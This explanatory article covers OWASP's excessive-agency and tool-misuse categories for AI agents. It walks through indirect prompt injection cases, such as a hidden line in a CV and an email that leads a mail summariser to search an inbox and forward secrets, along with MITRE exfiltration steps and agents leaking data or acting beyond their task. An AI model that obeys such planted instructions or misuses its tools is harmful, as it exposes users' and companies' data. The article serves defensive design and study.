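# Tool Misuse and Excessive Agency in Threat Frameworks for AI Agents

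## How an AI agent acts through tools

Security frameworks use the categories "excessive agency" and "tool misuse" for harm that AI agents do through software they have permission to use. An AI agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task done. Each action is a call to a tool, a function that reads from or acts on another system, such as a mailbox, database or command shell. A system has excessive agency when it has more functionality, permission or autonomy than its job needs, so that a bad output from the model can do damage. Tool misuse is an agent's harmful use of a legitimate tool that it is authorized to use.

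Both terms are widely used because of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. Its generative AI project started with a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models, in which excessive agency is sixth. Tool misuse is second in a later list for agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the initiative behind the agent list as the work of hundreds of contributors with open peer review. Each list is a simple threat taxonomy, which sorts the ways a system can come to harm into named classes. Designers can use it to check a design class by class, and investigators can use it to describe incidents in the same words. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a longer taxonomy for agents alone, and it treats tool misuse as related to excessive agency but with its own complications.

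### One pass through the loop

A language model only produces text. Without tools, it lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Tools let a program carry out those steps. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model still "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, ordinary code executes the request, and the result is added to the conversation.

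An AI office assistant, for example, might work for one employee in a company's purchasing department. It has four tools: read mail, search files, fetch a web address, and send mail. It works under the employee's account, so it can open every message and file the employee can, and the mail it sends carries the employee's name. The company lets it use all four tools without asking first.

Before the model starts on a request, the program puts descriptions of the four tools into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and the arguments it takes, such as a recipient, a subject and a body for sending mail. The model never receives the tools' code.

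Suppose a paper supplier asks when its contract comes up for renewal, and the employee asks the assistant to reply and to check whether the supplier's prices have changed. The model first outputs a call to the read-mail tool, with the supplier's name as the search term. The program reads the call, runs the search under the employee's credential (the password, token or key by which the mail server recognises an account) and adds the messages it finds to the context. That completes one pass, and the model runs again on the longer text.

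The supplier's message links to a price list, and in it the supplier asks for replies to go to its contracts desk with the contract number in the subject line. So the model calls the file search, which returns the contract, and then fetches the price list from the web. With both in its context, it calls the send mail tool to send the contracts desk a short reply with the renewal date, putting the contract number in the subject line. On the last pass, the model's output contains no tool call, only a note telling the employee that the reply has been sent and that prices are up four per cent. The program stops because it has no call to execute.

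Real agents work the same way, but over more steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent sends the model the whole history at every pass, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the history grows too long for the model, the program replaces it with a shorter version. Until then, the first tool call's output is still in the prompt at the fortieth call, in the same text as the user's request.

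An agent program and its tools can be written by different people. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that agent programs use to find and call the tools on a server. Anthropic proposed it in November 2024, and Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* that hundreds of companies had adopted it within months, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Under the current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the program requests a list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and argument formats. To use a tool, it sends the tool's name and the arguments. In the specification's example, a weather tool receives "New York" and returns a temperature and "partly cloudy". Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that, from the July 2026 version on, no session links a request to earlier ones. The protocol therefore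 gives a server that receives a request to send mail no information about what the agent read just before.

### Tools, credentials and checks

The damage a wrong tool call can do depends only partly on the model. The people who build and configure the system determine the rest by choosing which tools to offer, what each tool's credential allows, and whether anyone reviews a call before it runs.

An agent can act only through the tools on its list, because the program will not execute a call to a tool it does not have. Without the send tool, the office assistant could draft the reply to the supplier, but the employee would have to send it. Tools also differ greatly in breadth. In the list that Bolin reproduces, a weather tool takes a latitude and a longitude, while the shell tool takes any command that the computer can run. The list can change during a task, because an MCP server may notify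 the program that it now offers different tools. Whoever runs the server also supplies the tool descriptions, so the protocol requires programs to treat a server's annotations about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

Each tool uses a credential, and the system it connects to decides what to allow based on that credential. The mail server checks whether the account may send a message, but it has no information about why the message exists or whether the employee wanted it. The office assistant needs only a few supplier contracts and one mail thread for its task, but the employee's account also gives it access to performance reviews, salary letters and anything colleagues have shared over the years. Many agents instead use a machine account or an API key, whose permissions can be narrower or much broader than those of a person's account. OWASP warns that agents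 may inherit excessive permissions from either a user's session or a service token.

A model's output is only a request until the program acts on it, so software or a person can check a tool call and refuse it before it runs. Under the protocol, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards, the capitalized word marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement. Common developer tools make it easy to leave out human approval. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and developers who want human approval have to use the manual loop. Tools that Anthropic executes on its own servers, such as web search, have usually finished running before the developer's program is notified.

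Checks can also cover some tools but not others. OpenAI's coding agent confines its built-in shell tool to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Instructions that arrive as data

In the supplier task, the assistant wrote to the contracts desk and put the contract number in the subject line. The employee hadn't asked for either; the instructions came from the supplier's email. Following them was right in this case, but following instructions in emails is risky because anyone can send the employee one.

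Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a visitor to a public chatbot tells it to ignore its operator's rules. Indirect injection arrives in content the agent reads. In a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to that system can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. For the office assistant, possible attackers include everyone who knows the employee's address and everyone who can edit a web page or shared file that the assistant might open.

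The essay's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix. A model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, and David C points out that there is no distinction between instructions and data at that level.

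Developers label each part of the context with a role and train the model to rank the roles. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order as system instructions first, then the user's instructions, then anything in third-party content. The model learns this ranking, but no other part of the system enforces it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely a model's internal sense of roles follows the role labels in its input. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn only from their effect. They then applied it to a conversation that included some of the model's own reasoning. With correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages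 an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text, because the model was identifying reasoning by its style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

An agent that ignored every instruction in its tool results could not do its job. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that asks the user to confirm an order by entering a code from their inbox, and the supplier's request about the subject line is another example. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) goes further and argues that the distinction between data and instructions is the wrong one to use. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has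 approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim, and the refund should depend on whether it is true.

One test used 4,200 pairs of business emails in which the two emails differed by a single clause. One email claimed that the assistant had authority to act, for instance that company policy had already authorised it to send acknowledgements, and the other made an ordinary request. Two widely used injection detectors could not tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant running on the open model Llama 3.3 still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that did not, so the false claim added little. Most of the failure came from the model misidentifying what the user had delegated. A version trained specifically against injection did worse, at 88% and 85%. Llama 3.3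 is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better at keeping to a request for a summary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's broader argument does not depend on the model. An attacker can always supply a context that, if true, would make the harmful action appropriate, and a defender who refuses to believe such contexts will also refuse honest ones. The argument is informal, and it is strongest for an agent that has to decide from the message alone. An assistant that can look up the approval in the company's records has better evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that more context helps, but they add that it gives attackers something new to corrupt.

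Training reduces the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it covers. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the known defences reduce the risk only partially and offer no general solution. In June, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026). David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. They propose treating the model as an untrusted component,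 much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing the rules in the software around it.

David C suggests that designers estimate the stakes by assuming an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. With the office assistant's tools, an attacker could read the employee's mail, search the company's files, fetch any web address and write to anyone in the employee's name.

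## Excessive agency: too much functionality, permission or autonomy

The severity of that worst outcome depends partly on whether the system has excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions when a model's outputs are "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated", whatever causes the model to malfunction.

Excessive agency is a condition of the system because it does not depend on what causes the malfunction. It exists before any attack and may do no harm for years. For example, a mail assistant may only need to read mail but also be able to send it. An attacker's email might instruct it to forward a contract to a stranger. Without an attacker, the model might invent a colleague's address and send the contract there, or a weak model might mistake a request to summarise a thread for a request to answer it. All three failures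 require the ability to send. OWASP's list of triggers includes badly written prompts, poorly performing models, direct and indirect prompt injection, a compromised tool called earlier in the task and, in multi-agent systems, another agent that has been compromised. Training the model to resist injection removes one of these triggers, but the assistant can still send mail when it only needs to read it.

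### Three root causes and how to test for them

OWASP traces the condition to three root causes, and a system can have more than one of them.

Excessive functionality means that the agent can call functions its job does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might pick a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them, or a team might try one tool, switch to a better one, and leave the first connected. OWASP also counts a tool that should run one shell command but fails to block others. *Excessive agency vs. least agency*, Pomaranski's post for the security company ThreatLocker, explains how this happens to careful teams. The ready-made mail connector has no read-only version, and a team with a product to ship tends to skip the extra work of removing the functions it doesn't need.

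A tool has excessive permissions when the credential it uses grants more access than the tool needs. A tool meant to read a database may log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A tool meant to read the current user's documents may log in with a privileged account that can open every user's documents.

Excessive autonomy means the system carries out high-impact actions without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

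A designer can find out which cause is responsible by removing the function, narrowing the credential, or adding a check, one change at a time. After each change, the designer tests whether the harm is still possible and whether the agent can still do its job. Testing the job is necessary because removing a function always prevents the harm done through it, even when the agent needs that function.

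The tests give different results for OWASP's examples. The repository agent's delete function is excessive because removing it prevents deletions and still lets the agent read. The document reader that logs in as a privileged user has excessive permission. It needs its read function to do its job, but a credential limited to the user's own files would let it keep working while protecting everyone else's. An assistant that tidies folders at the user's request needs both the delete function and the right to delete. Its autonomy is excessive, since only a confirmation step helps.

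The check can be automated. OWASP also recommends complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system validates every request against its rules. Developers should have the mail server or database determine whether an action is allowed, rather than leave that decision to the model.

### The mail summariser

OWASP's main example has all three causes. A personal assistant app has access to a user's mailbox to summarise incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker emails the user instructions for the model, which then searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker's address. OWASP gives three fixes, any one of which stops the theft.

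The first is a plugin that can only read mail. The attacker's message still fools the model, but the model has no send function to call.

The second fix keeps the send function but limits the app's credential to read access. The user grants this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. If the model is tricked into calling the send function, the plugin passes on the request, but the mail server rejects it.

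With the third fix, the app can send a message only after the user has reviewed the draft and pressed the button. The user sees a draft they never asked for, which would give private information to a stranger, and does not send it.

None of these fixes makes the model harder to fool, and some are more reliable than others. The first depends on the plugin's code, so it fails if the developer later adds another tool that uses the same full credential. The second still works in that case because the mail server enforces it. The third depends on a person's attention, and someone who approves forty drafts a day may well approve another without reading it. It also doesn't suit a summariser, which has no reason to produce drafts. However, it is the only one of the three that works for an assistant that has to send mail, because the other two block sending.

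The fixes also prevent only theft by email. A manipulated summariser can still write a false summary, because writing summaries is its function. The summary could leave out a warning from the bank or include an instruction to ring the attacker's number. If the app could also fetch web addresses, the attacker would have another way to get the data out.

OWASP adds that limiting how fast the app can send mail would reduce the damage without preventing it. That advice dates from the 2023 version of the entry, *LLM08*, in which the same attack ended with the attacker sending spam from the mailbox. A cap of ten messages an hour would disrupt most spam campaigns but do little against theft, since a single message can contain a stolen password.

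### The difference from improper output handling

OWASP has a separate entry for improper output handling, which covers software that uses a model's output without validating or cleaning it first. For example, a chatbot's answer might contain a script, which the visitor's browser runs because the website displayed the answer without neutralising it. This can happen even if the chatbot has no tools, because the fault lies in the website, which treated untrusted text as code.

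In the mail theft, by contrast, the model's call to the send function is well formed, with a valid address, a subject and a body, so it would pass a check of format alone. The fault is that the summariser could send mail at all.

Some cases fall under both headings. The tool that should run one shell command but accepts others gives the agent too much functionality because it does not check the model's output. OWASP brought the two headings closer in 2025, when it added sanitizing inputs and outputs to its 2023 advice on excessive agency.

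### From eighth place to third

The entry ranked eighth in the first list in 2023, sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the August 2026 edition. All three editions list the same three root causes, and most of the rewording between them follows changes in how developers build these systems.

The 2025 text replaces the 2023 term "plugins" with "extensions" and notes that vendors also call them tools, skills or plugins. It adds that agents call a model repeatedly, feeding earlier results into later calls, and it lists a compromised peer agent as a new trigger. Its definition now includes "manipulated" outputs as well as "unexpected" and "ambiguous" ones.

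The more important change in the advice concerns human approval. In 2023 OWASP recommended that a human approve "all actions" before the system takes them, and in 2025 only "high-impact actions". The older rule made sense for a chatbot with one plugin, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for a single request would be useless if a person had to approve each one. Under the narrower rule, someone has to decide which actions are high-impact. OWASP evidently counts sending mail as one, because its third fix for the summariser still has the user review every message.

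According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 entry keeps the definition and root causes, and now advises minimising the agent's "tools", their functionality and their permissions. A comparison of the two editions by the security firm Citadelo, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), found the recommendations on excessive agency little changed, although the whole document had grown from 46 pages to 122. The clearest addition is a reference to OWASP's separate list for agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP now applies the older list to models used as components of an application, and the agent list to models that act, with their own tools and memory. This division fits excessive agency poorly, because the risk is on the older list but a model without tools can hardly have excessive agency.

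### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to process the records. Enough detail to sort was available for 6,639 of them (86%).

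The final ranking gives a community vote three quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. The project leaders kept the vote dominant so that a single noisy year of data could not override the experience of hundreds of practitioners. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

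Excessive agency rose three places. Unbounded consumption, which covers attackers or runaway agents using up computing time and money, rose the most, from tenth to sixth.

Prompt injection stayed first even though the incident record alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. The published weights do not fully explain this. If OWASP had averaged ranks, an entry ranked first by the vote and eleventh by incidents would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. That is worse than the 2 that sensitive information disclosure would have scored, since both the vote and the incidents ranked it second. OWASP presumably averaged a finer score, in which a big lead in the vote counts for more than one place.

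OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would be just as low if attacks were rare or if victims seldom noticed them. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted and how many the defences blocked.

The practitioners' vote and the incidents agree on excessive agency. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says they agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. Citadelo, however, reports that OWASP says this of sensitive information disclosure. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the voters read about many of the same incidents.

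The record shows that failures of this kind happen in real systems. Wilson recalls that the risks were purely theoretical when the project drew up its first list. But the record does not give a rate, since nobody knows how many agents were running. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. If incidents tripled while the number of agents grew tenfold, the number of incidents per agent would have fallen. A count also does not measure severity, since an entry in a vulnerability database may describe a flaw that a researcher reported before anyone exploited it.

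Incidents are also difficult to sort because excessive agency is a condition, while other entries name triggers or results. The theft from the mail summariser begins with prompt injection, depends on excessive agency and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information, which are the top three entries in the 2026 list. If each incident gets only one label, this theft counts towards only one of the three totals, so the totals depend partly on a labelling convention.

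### Excessive compared with what?

In describing the root causes of excessive agency, OWASP calls a function or permission excessive when the system's "intended operation" does not need it. OWASP's definition of excessive agency omits this standard. Read literally, the definition covers any system that can do damage when its model goes wrong, even one with only the tools its job requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced with OWASP, applies the same idea to all three causes, describing them as more functionality, permissions or autonomy "than necessary".

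That works for a mail summariser, which has one job. The purchasing department's office assistant has no fixed job. It may answer a supplier, look for a delivery note or compare prices online. Over a month it will use all four of its tools, and many of the files it can open might matter for some request. None of its tools is excessive for the full range of requests the employee may make, and perhaps few of its permissions are. But an attacker who fools it can still steal mail, as in OWASP's example.

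One answer is to compare the agent's powers with the current request. A request for a summary does not require sending anything, so the program could withhold the send tool until a later request calls for it. This works well when the request determines what the agent needs before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, but often the request does not. In the supplier task, the address of the contracts desk came from the supplier's email, so a program that had fixed the recipient beforehand would have blocked the correct reply.

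OWASP's third root cause, excessive autonomy, is more useful here because it can be applied without knowing the task. In the 2025 text, autonomy is excessive when a system fails to "independently verify and approve high-impact actions". Deleting a folder or writing to someone outside the company is hard to undo, whatever the user asked for. A general assistant can keep its tools and still meet this standard if something other than the model checks high-impact calls.

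The drawback is interruption, and it is hard to separate high-impact actions from low-impact ones by type. For example, an email containing a renewal date is harmless, but attaching the salary list makes it harmful. Pomaranski describes an agent that can use its permission to send mail either to send out meeting notes or to send every contact in the address book a different message. Pomaranski recommends OWASP's principle of least agency, which limits how freely an agent may use its legitimate access.

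Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the whole approach. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance when it generates new behaviour on every run. The first point is about what the job requires. An agent that repairs code needs to change code, so that power is not excessive by OWASP's standard, but a mail summariser still has no reason to send mail.

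The second point is stronger, but a mail server can refuse every message from the summariser without predicting what the summariser will do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, notes in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. Maccherone's objection is strongest when the agent needs to send mail, because the rule must then distinguish good messages from bad ones.

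## Tool misuse: harm through tools the agent may use

An agent can cause harm even with tools it needs, for example by sending the wrong email. OWASP has a separate category for this harm, tool misuse, which entered its guidance in February 2025 as threat T2 in the first edition of *Agentic AI*, its longer taxonomy for agents. In T2, attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while it stays "within authorized permissions". In OWASP's simplest example, an attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one.

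When a stranger's email leads the office assistant to search the company's files, the assistant uses its own permissions, so no access control fails. OWASP considers tool misuse hard to detect because an agent can chain tools, using the output of one in a call to the next, and every action in the sequence can seem legitimate.

### From attacks to harm with any cause

T2 does not cover accidents. Suppose the purchasing employee asks the office assistant to compare quotes from two paper suppliers and ask the more expensive one for a better price. In its email to that supplier, the assistant tries to strengthen its case by mentioning the rival's price, which the rival had given in confidence. This is not T2, because nobody manipulated the assistant. The same taxonomy has an entry for harm without malicious input, T7, but it fits this careless disclosure poorly because OWASP reserves it for misaligned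 strategies that emerge from a model's reasoning and excludes random error.

The later category, ASI02 or "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", does cover the email. It is part of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. The AI monitoring company Galileo's guide *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, lists four causes of misuse: prompt injection, misalignment (the model pursues something its users do not want), unsafe delegation (an agent hands over work without adequate limits) and ambiguous instructions. In such misuse, the agent stays within its privileges but applies a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way". The employee never told the assistant to keep the rival's price secret, so the leak is a case of ambiguous instructions.

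Unlike T2, ASI02 doesn't require an attacker, so an investigator can classify a harmful tool call without first finding out who or what prompted it. Excessive agency has the same advantage. But ASI02 is vaguer than T2, because someone has to decide which uses of a tool are unsafe or unintended.

Later texts differ on whether the cause of an unsafe tool call matters. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, applies ASI02 whenever an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges, whatever the cause, so it would include the leaked price. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives auditors a stricter procedure. They start from a tool call and trace back to what influenced it and forward to what it changed. Misuse requires that the arguments carry a high-risk operation, that untrusted content or abnormal feedback influenced the call,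 and that the effects went beyond the scope of the original task.

An auditor who required all three conditions would probably miss the leaked price, since an email to a known supplier looks low-risk and no hostile text prompted it. The scope condition is still the most useful part of the procedure because it compares a call's effects with the task, while the mail server can compare the call only with the account's permissions.

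Some accounts of ASI02 still focus on attackers. In the January 2026 slides by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10, attackers influence which tool the agent picks or which arguments it supplies, and the resulting sequence of calls remains "in policy".

### The forms it takes

An agent can misuse tools through its choice of arguments or target, the number of calls it makes, or their order. It can also misunderstand what a tool does. In *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, Gaurav M and Goodman submitted a draft of ASI02 for other OWASP volunteers to review, and several of the published examples come from that draft.

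- Harmful arguments: the booking agent's order for 500 seats.
- Wrong target: a tool accepts the command "clean old items", and text from an attacker leads the agent to delete valid records as if they were old. This is Sotiropoulos's example.
- Runaway repetition: a planning agent keeps calling a service that charges for each use, until the bill or the load becomes the damage. Gaurav M and Goodman call this loop amplification.
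- Misleading tool descriptions: someone publishes an overly broad description in a shared registry, and an agent that relies on it leaks sensitive data by calling the tool. OWASP's *Agentic AI* lists this under the abuse of protocols between agents.
- Unsafe chains: a customer service agent extracts the records of high-value customers and then sends them out through an automated email system. This is one of OWASP's scenarios for T2.

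Most of these examples involve an attacker, but the same calls can result from honest mistakes. One reviewer of the draft proposed a case in which an agent reads a wrong income figure and enters it in the company's accounts, using the right tool and a well-formed call.

Tool misuse can also have consequences beyond the tool itself. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) applies T2 to cars in which one agent plans the driving strategy. If that agent trusts manipulated tool results, its routes can shift to fit the attacker's data. A later check may still approve the plan because every step followed procedure.

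The draft entry included a chain of tool calls in which an agent reads a database, exports the result as a spreadsheet file and emails it outside the company. A reviewer assigned this example to identity and privilege abuse, and its removal was agreed in the reply. Yet the seven attack patterns that Bhavsar and colleagues attribute to the finished entry include a similar chain, in which an agent forwards the results of an internal query to an outside address. Keeping chains in the category makes sense, because the agent in the draft's example uses its own identity and access at every step.

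### Borders with the neighbouring categories

Changing one fact at a time in the supplier email shows where ASI02 meets the other entries on OWASP's agent list.

If the more expensive supplier had hidden a line in its quote telling the assistant to reveal the rival's price, the case would also be agent goal hijack (ASI01), in which an attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent. The email might be identical. Goal hijack concerns how the agent came to make the call, while tool misuse concerns what it did with the tool, so many incidents belong under both. But a hijacked assistant that only gives the employee a false comparison of the quotes has not misused its mail tool.

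In a variant of this example, there is no hidden line, and the employee has no right to open the rival's quote. The assistant opens it with a token left in its memory from a finance manager's session. This is identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), because the assistant uses authority that does not belong to the task. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists such cached credentials among the common patterns.

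The border is less clear when one agent asks another for help. One reviewer of the ASI02 draft suggested checking whether the requesting agent had posed as someone else, for instance with a forged token. If so, the main problem is identity, but if it only persuaded the other agent to do something that agent was already authorised to do, the problem is tool misuse. PointGuard AI puts the persuasion case under ASI03, as a confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own. The reviewer's test fits the wording of ASI02 better, since the persuaded agent stays within its own privileges.

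For the supply chain entry (ASI04), suppose the assistant writes a proper email to the right recipient, without the rival's price, but the mail tool secretly sends a copy to a stranger. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI systems, describes a real case involving an MCP mail server. Its publisher first released legitimate versions. After the server passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released an update that added their own address as a hidden recipient of every message.

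Gaurav M and Goodman assigned legitimate tools that an agent uses unsafely to ASI02, and poisoned, impersonated or malicious tools to ASI04. The finished ASI02 entry follows this division less strictly. According to Bhavsar and colleagues, its patterns include altered tool descriptions and malicious tools with names close to trusted ones. Altered descriptions can belong to both categories. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that malicious instructions in one tool's description can change an agent's behaviour, and the agent may then misuse a different tool that works as intended.

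Finally, suppose the more expensive supplier's quote contains code, and a flaw in the file tool makes it run that code when the assistant opens the document. This is unexpected code execution (ASI05). The assistant has no tool for running code, so the supplier has found a way to run it that the company did not know about.

If the company had given the assistant a command shell, sources would disagree on the classification. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution* treats misuse of a tool that exists to execute commands as ASI02, and OWASP's *Agentic AI* has a matching scenario under T2, in which an injected prompt leads an agent to run a malicious command in its shell. Sotiropoulos's summary of ASI05, however, includes shell execution triggered by crafted prompts. Zealynx's division is easier to apply, because it depends on whether the operator meant to let the agent run commands.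 Some cases are still mixed, such as when one tool writes files and another automatically runs whatever appears in a folder. Zealynx puts those under ASI05.

### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's steps

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a different kind of framework called ATLAS. It lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems and groups them by purpose, such as discovery or exfiltration (getting data out). Several of these techniques concern an agent's tools.

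An attacker who wants the office assistant's files might use three MITRE techniques in turn. The first, *Tool Definitions*, is to discover which tools the agent has, since an ability to send email gives the attacker a way to get data out. The second, *AI Agent Tools*, is to prompt the agent to retrieve data with those tools. The third, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, is to have the agent put sensitive information into a tool's arguments, such as the body of an email, as part of a seemingly legitimate action. If the attacker wanted to do damage instead, the final step would be *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*.

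Under OWASP's agent list, the whole theft would count as tool misuse, probably caused by goal hijack. The ATLAS description is more useful to a security team deciding what to look for at each stage, but less useful to a designer, because a technique does not identify the system feature that made it possible. ATLAS also does not cover the accidental leak to the supplier, since its techniques are things that adversaries do.

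The two frameworks also group tools differently. MITRE's exfiltration technique covers both legitimate tools that an attacker abuses and malicious tools that an attacker supplies, while ASI02 and ASI04 separate these cases. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes a separate technique for tampering with a tool, which includes changing its parameters, description or hidden logic.

MITRE renamed its general technique for making an agent use its tools from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in an October release (*Updates*, 2025). The release also listed several new agent techniques that MITRE had worked on with Zenity, an AI agent security company. The new name suits tool misuse better, because an attacker who gets the office assistant to email a file has not compromised the mail tool.

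According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS files this general technique under both privilege escalation and execution. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* notes that an attacker may gain increased privileges through the applications connected to an agent. This is consistent with OWASP's requirement that the agent stay within its permissions, because the attacker becomes able to do whatever the agent can without any change to the agent's own permissions.

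### Is tool misuse just excessive agency?

OWASP separates tool misuse from excessive agency, but its stated reason is weak. *Agentic AI* describes tool misuse as only "partially covered" by excessive agency, because agents keep memory between sessions and delegate work to other agents. These features can make misuse more likely and harder to trace, but an agent can have both and still have more access than it needs. The 2025 entry on excessive agency also already accounts for repeated model calls and compromised peer agents.

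Many published examples of tool misuse are also examples of excessive agency. The first example in Gaurav M and Goodman's draft is an email summariser that can also send and delete messages, which is close to OWASP's main example of excessive agency. A reviewer asked whether this was "a classic permissions problem". The reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but that the result also depends on how the model uses those permissions when it coordinates many tools. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes over-privilege among the causes of ASI02, and the security company Adversa AI attributes the category directly to excessive agency.

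The longer worked cases support the same conclusion. Bhavsar and colleagues describe a bank's research agent and an attacker who poses as a newly hired relationship manager. The attacker asks for the holdings of every client in the wealthiest group, supposedly for a dashboard, and the agent writes them to a shared table the attacker can read. A query tool limited to one client at a time, from the manager's own list, would have prevented this. In *ASI02 Tool Misuse*, jinnu92 describes an emailed request that leads a support agent to search accounts, generate a report and send it to a recipient the attacker chose. jinnu92 stresses that every stage uses authorised channels, but a notification tool that accepts any recipient probably does more than the job requires.

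Extending this argument to every misuse would make "excessive" mean only that harm was possible. Any harmful call would show that the system permitted more than it needed, because the system allowed the call and no legitimate task required it. A designer who followed this standard would have to remove almost every permission, since almost all of them could support a harmful call.

The more practical test is whether the agent could still do its job with less functionality or permission, and the supplier email case differs from the bank case on this point. The assistant has to read both quotes to compare them, and it has to write to the more expensive supplier to ask for a better price. If the company removes either tool, blocks either file or bars that recipient, the assistant cannot do what the employee asked. So it has neither too much functionality nor too much permission for this request.

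If the assistant sends mail to outsiders without review, OWASP's 2025 text would count the missing check as excessive autonomy. But misuse can still happen when the employee has to approve every message. *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a training lesson from the software security company Snyk, shows how with an invented example. A customer's support ticket includes language copied from an internal email, telling staff to retrieve all related records and confirm externally. A help-desk agent fetches the customer's full profile, including billing history and internal notes, and drafts a reply containing sensitive details. The support worker skims the confident, professional draft and approves it. Over the next hour, several customers receive more data than they should.

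Snyk's agent could open any customer's record, so its permissions were excessive and the example alone does not separate tool misuse from excessive agency. But the review could have failed without that excess. The purchasing employee could just as easily approve a persuasive email asking for a lower price without noticing that it reveals the rival's price. In that case, the assistant would have only the tools and permissions it needed, with a person checking its work, and the leak would still be tool misuse. Saying that a failed check does not count as a check would again define excess by the outcome.

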